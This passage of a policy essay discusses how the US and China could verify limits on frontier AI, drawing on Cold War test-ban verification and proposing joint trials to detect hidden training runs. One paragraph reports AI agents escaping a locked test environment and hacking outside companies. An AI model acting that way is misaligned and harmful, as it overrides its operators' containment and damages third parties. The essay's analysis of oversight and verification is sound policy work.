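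Their point about the law is a good reason to refuse an unverified deal. Lawsuits, journalists and former employees would probably expose an American breach sooner than a Chinese one, so Washington needs a monitor more than Beijing does. The argument about slowing the leader applies to a cap but not to a duty to declare. The legal brief shows only that inspectors can't tell what people use a model for, and the example agreement doesn't require them to.

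Dodge and Hochberg favour stricter export controls, which also depend on knowing where the chips are. As evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, they cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Stricter export controls would require officials to trace the same chips through the same countries, without any help from China.

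McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, wants an agreement eventually but not yet. He led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and previously worked on arms control with Russia. Writing before the May summit, he estimated the US lead at eight months and thought much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He expects China to refuse serious limits or break them while it believes it can catch up. If China fell far behind, he thinks it would want even modest limits on American AI, and would comply with the agreement for fear that the US would use its superior models to detect cheating. For now, he would limit talks to safety and put "maximum pressure" on China's chip supply.

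McGuire also says that any agreement today would be impossible to verify. That overstates the difficulty of verifying chip counts and very large training runs, but it is about right for hidden work inside a declared data centre.

### Talks in which nobody owes anything

A Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, rejects the arms control model. It proposes that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to share methods for testing models and making them safer, without negotiating. Triolo, the analyst who expected the first talks to concentrate on definitions, wanted those talks to set up a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think even such a mechanism is too ambitious for the next phase.

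They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government takes precautions for its own reasons, whether or not the other does. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example, since each country already wanted to keep humans in control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly suggests sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control.

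This approach needs no monitor because it creates no obligations, but it can't get either country to accept limits that would put it at a disadvantage if the other didn't accept them too. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, once trust has grown.

### Checking before trusting

Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that verification should come before trust. Dong, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, points out that Cold War rivals used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other. For AI, Dong calls for repeatable tests run by third parties and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Scientists from both countries would help design the checks, which would continue after a model's release.

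Dong also complains that American institutions write most of the standards for judging American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" now serve industrial policy as well as safety. It would therefore be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a monitor that simply applied American tests. The essay quotes a speech by Xi approvingly, but Dong is an academic, not a government spokesperson. It is about how models behave, and doesn't propose declaring training runs or opening data centres to inspectors.

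Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and 11 colleagues, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, published their paper on verification. They discuss three complementary approaches, one based on oversight, one on proofs and one on infrastructure, and call for research into verification that both countries can trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that governments and companies would have to help find arrangements acceptable to both sides. The paper shows that Chinese scholars can work openly with Western ones on verifying AI limits, but it isn't evidence that the Chinese government would accept such limits.

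In the United States, much of the public support for verified limits comes from people who build AI. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary and were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

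In September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A company that slows down can't make a Chinese competitor do the same, so it has a strong reason to want its government to negotiate verified limits.

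Supporters of verification disagree about what it should be for. Scher and colleagues would use it to halt the development of more dangerous AI while people kept using today's systems. The think tank IFP would have the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that leaders have the option later. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both developing verification technology and extending the American lead, since a longer lead would allow more time and increase US leverage.

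### When a leader gains from a warning

Whether a country that is ahead should want any of this depends on what it would gain. A simple model can estimate that gain for the advance warnings in the example agreement.

Suppose that a single run could put a country decisively ahead, and that winning in this way is worth *V*. The leader has a chance *q* of starting such a run this year, and the laggard has a smaller chance *r*. A government that receives a warning manages to cancel out the advantage in a fraction *h* of cases, perhaps by speeding up its own work. Warnings also bring each side a benefit *b* at no cost to the other, such as fewer panicked crash programmes and more time to prepare for a model that might escape control. Compared with having no agreement, the leader gains

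*b* − *hV*(*q* − *r*)

and the laggard gains

*b* + *hV*(*q* − *r*).

The leader gives more useful warnings than it receives, and the laggard gains what the leader loses this way. In this model, the laggard therefore always gains, but the leader gains only if the shared benefit is larger than what it gives away. The table uses invented values, with *h* set to one half.

| Situation | *V* | *q* | *r* | *b* | Leader's gain | Laggard's gain |
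|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead soon fades | 20 | 30% | 5% | 5 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| A lead lasts, and the race is close | 100 | 30% | 22% | 5 | +1 | +9 |
| A lead lasts, and the leader is far ahead | 100 | 30% | 5% | 5 | −7.5 | +17.5 |
| The same, with a serious shared danger | 100 | 30% | 5% | 20 | +7.5 | +32.5 |

Whether Washington and Beijing would accept a monitor depends mostly on how much they value winning compared with the shared benefit. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News. A president who believes that and thinks his country is far ahead has little reason to give warnings. Many of the letter's signatories presumably think the shared danger is much greater. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made aggressive joint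 action very difficult.

The table also shows a problem with McGuire's plan. A wider American lead would make Beijing more interested in a deal, as he predicts, but Washington less interested. McGuire could reply that the United States could then demand better terms, which is plausible, but China would have less reason to accept an agreement that mostly burdened it.

Monitoring matters most in a close race. Suppose the trailing country hides its decisive runs and the monitor finds only half of them in time. If the shared benefit stays the same, the leader's gain in a close race falls from +1 to −4.5, which is roughly what Dodge and Hochberg fear. If the leader is far ahead, its loss grows only from 7.5 to 8.75, because it was getting few useful warnings to begin with. Better monitoring could therefore make the agreement worthwhile for a leader with a close rival, but not for one that is far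 ahead and sees little shared danger.

The model leaves out the secrets that monitoring might reveal and the smuggled chips that China would have to declare, so China might refuse a monitor even where the table shows a gain. It also assumes that both governments know who is ahead. Around 1960, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, until satellites showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. A country that is ahead but believes it is behind could gain a lot from accurate information.

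### What has moved rivals before

McGuire suggests that the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made arms control possible. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a limited test ban within about nine months, and that China's leaders have never had a comparable experience. But the two sides agreed on a test ban quickly only because they left out underground explosions, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

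AI has already had smaller shocks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two months later, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel but not on inspections.

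Joint technical work has a longer record. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool seismic readings to detect nuclear tests. Its members had no authority to decide whether to ban tests. They kept meeting after American, British and Soviet talks on a complete ban collapsed in 1980, and through some of the most hostile years of the Cold War.

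The group learned mainly by running trials. In 1984 dozens of countries measured seismic waves and sent the arrival times and sizes over the weather services' network. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings. A larger trial began in 1995, with stations reporting to an experimental data centre near Washington. By then governments were negotiating the complete ban. They finished in 1996, and the treaty's monitoring network drew heavily on the group's work.

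The work took 20 years, and the end of the Cold War did more than seismology to make the treaty possible. But when governments were ready to negotiate, scientists from both sides had already tested a system together. Without that, the negotiators would probably have needed several more years or argued again about whether anyone could detect a test.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was much faster and dealt with a narrower dispute. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, largely because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Seismologists estimated an explosion's size, *Y* kilotons, from the magnitude of the seismic waves:

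magnitude = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

The value of *a* depends on the rock. Waves travelled more efficiently from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than from the American one in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. If *a* was 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan, anyone who used the Nevada value would overestimate the size of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 440. American experts knew about the difference but disagreed about how much to correct for it.

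The Reagan administration preferred to measure explosions with a cable placed in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods. Their scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada the following August and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol that allowed both methods. The treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed but only three years after the governments agreed to the experiment.

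Political relations had already improved by 1987, so the experiment was partly a result of goodwill. It still gave the two sides measurements to discuss, instead of arguing in general terms about whose method to trust. Private scientists had also acted before the governments did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet test site.

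### Joint work on AI, and how fast it would have to go

A close AI equivalent of the 1988 experiment would use one small cluster in each country. The host would run declared inference and sometimes hide a training run inside it, and engineers from both sides would try to find the hidden work with network taps, power meters and recomputation. The trial could use older chips and already published models, so it would reveal few secrets. IFP has proposed that national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together, and those institutes could provide the staff if China agreed to take part.

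Shared test methods would be easier to start with, but both governments would have to send people who understand them. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks and the Chinese sent diplomats. R Street now has a similar worry about the American side, because Bessent's Treasury has been leading the talks. The Group of Scientific Experts avoided this problem because it had scientists from both sides and a purely technical task.

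Chinese experts have also proposed that the two sides rehearse an AI emergency together, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an AI system's action was unauthorised or still under investigation. But Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks they would again wait for the leadership to decide on a response, which could take days, AsiaOne reports. IAPS would include technical officials and company representatives in the incident dialogue. This might help the two sides recognise an accident sooner, but officials would still need permission to reply.

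An incident channel would give officials practice in exchanging uncomfortable information, but they would learn nothing from it about undeclared training runs. A joint trial of equipment would be better preparation for the example agreement.

AI progress leaves little time to work out verification. If training efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, methods would be about 2.3 times as efficient after nine months, the time it took to prepare and carry out the 1988 experiment. They would be 27 times as efficient after three years, the time from the decision to hold that experiment until the treaty took effect. Harack and colleagues allowed even longer, five years, for making data-centre rules verifiable. A process as long as the 18 years between the creation of the Group of Scientific Experts and the start of the final test ban negotiations would be far too slow.

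A trial would therefore have to begin before the two governments agreed on any limits, and engineers would have to repeat it as the hardware changed. R Street would probably accept a trial because it would bind nobody, and it is close to the technical exchange MacCarthy and Schonander want. Dodge and Hochberg would probably still object, because Chinese engineers would learn something about American equipment.

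Congress might object too. Business Standard reports that an alleged espionage scandal at Nvidia has emboldened members who want stricter export controls, so this is a bad time to propose sending American engineers and monitoring equipment to a Chinese data centre. A neutral country could host the first trial, using chips that both sides had bought openly. That would test the equipment without requiring either government to let anyone into its data centres. Washington and Beijing would still have to open a real data centre to find out whether the system works at full scale.
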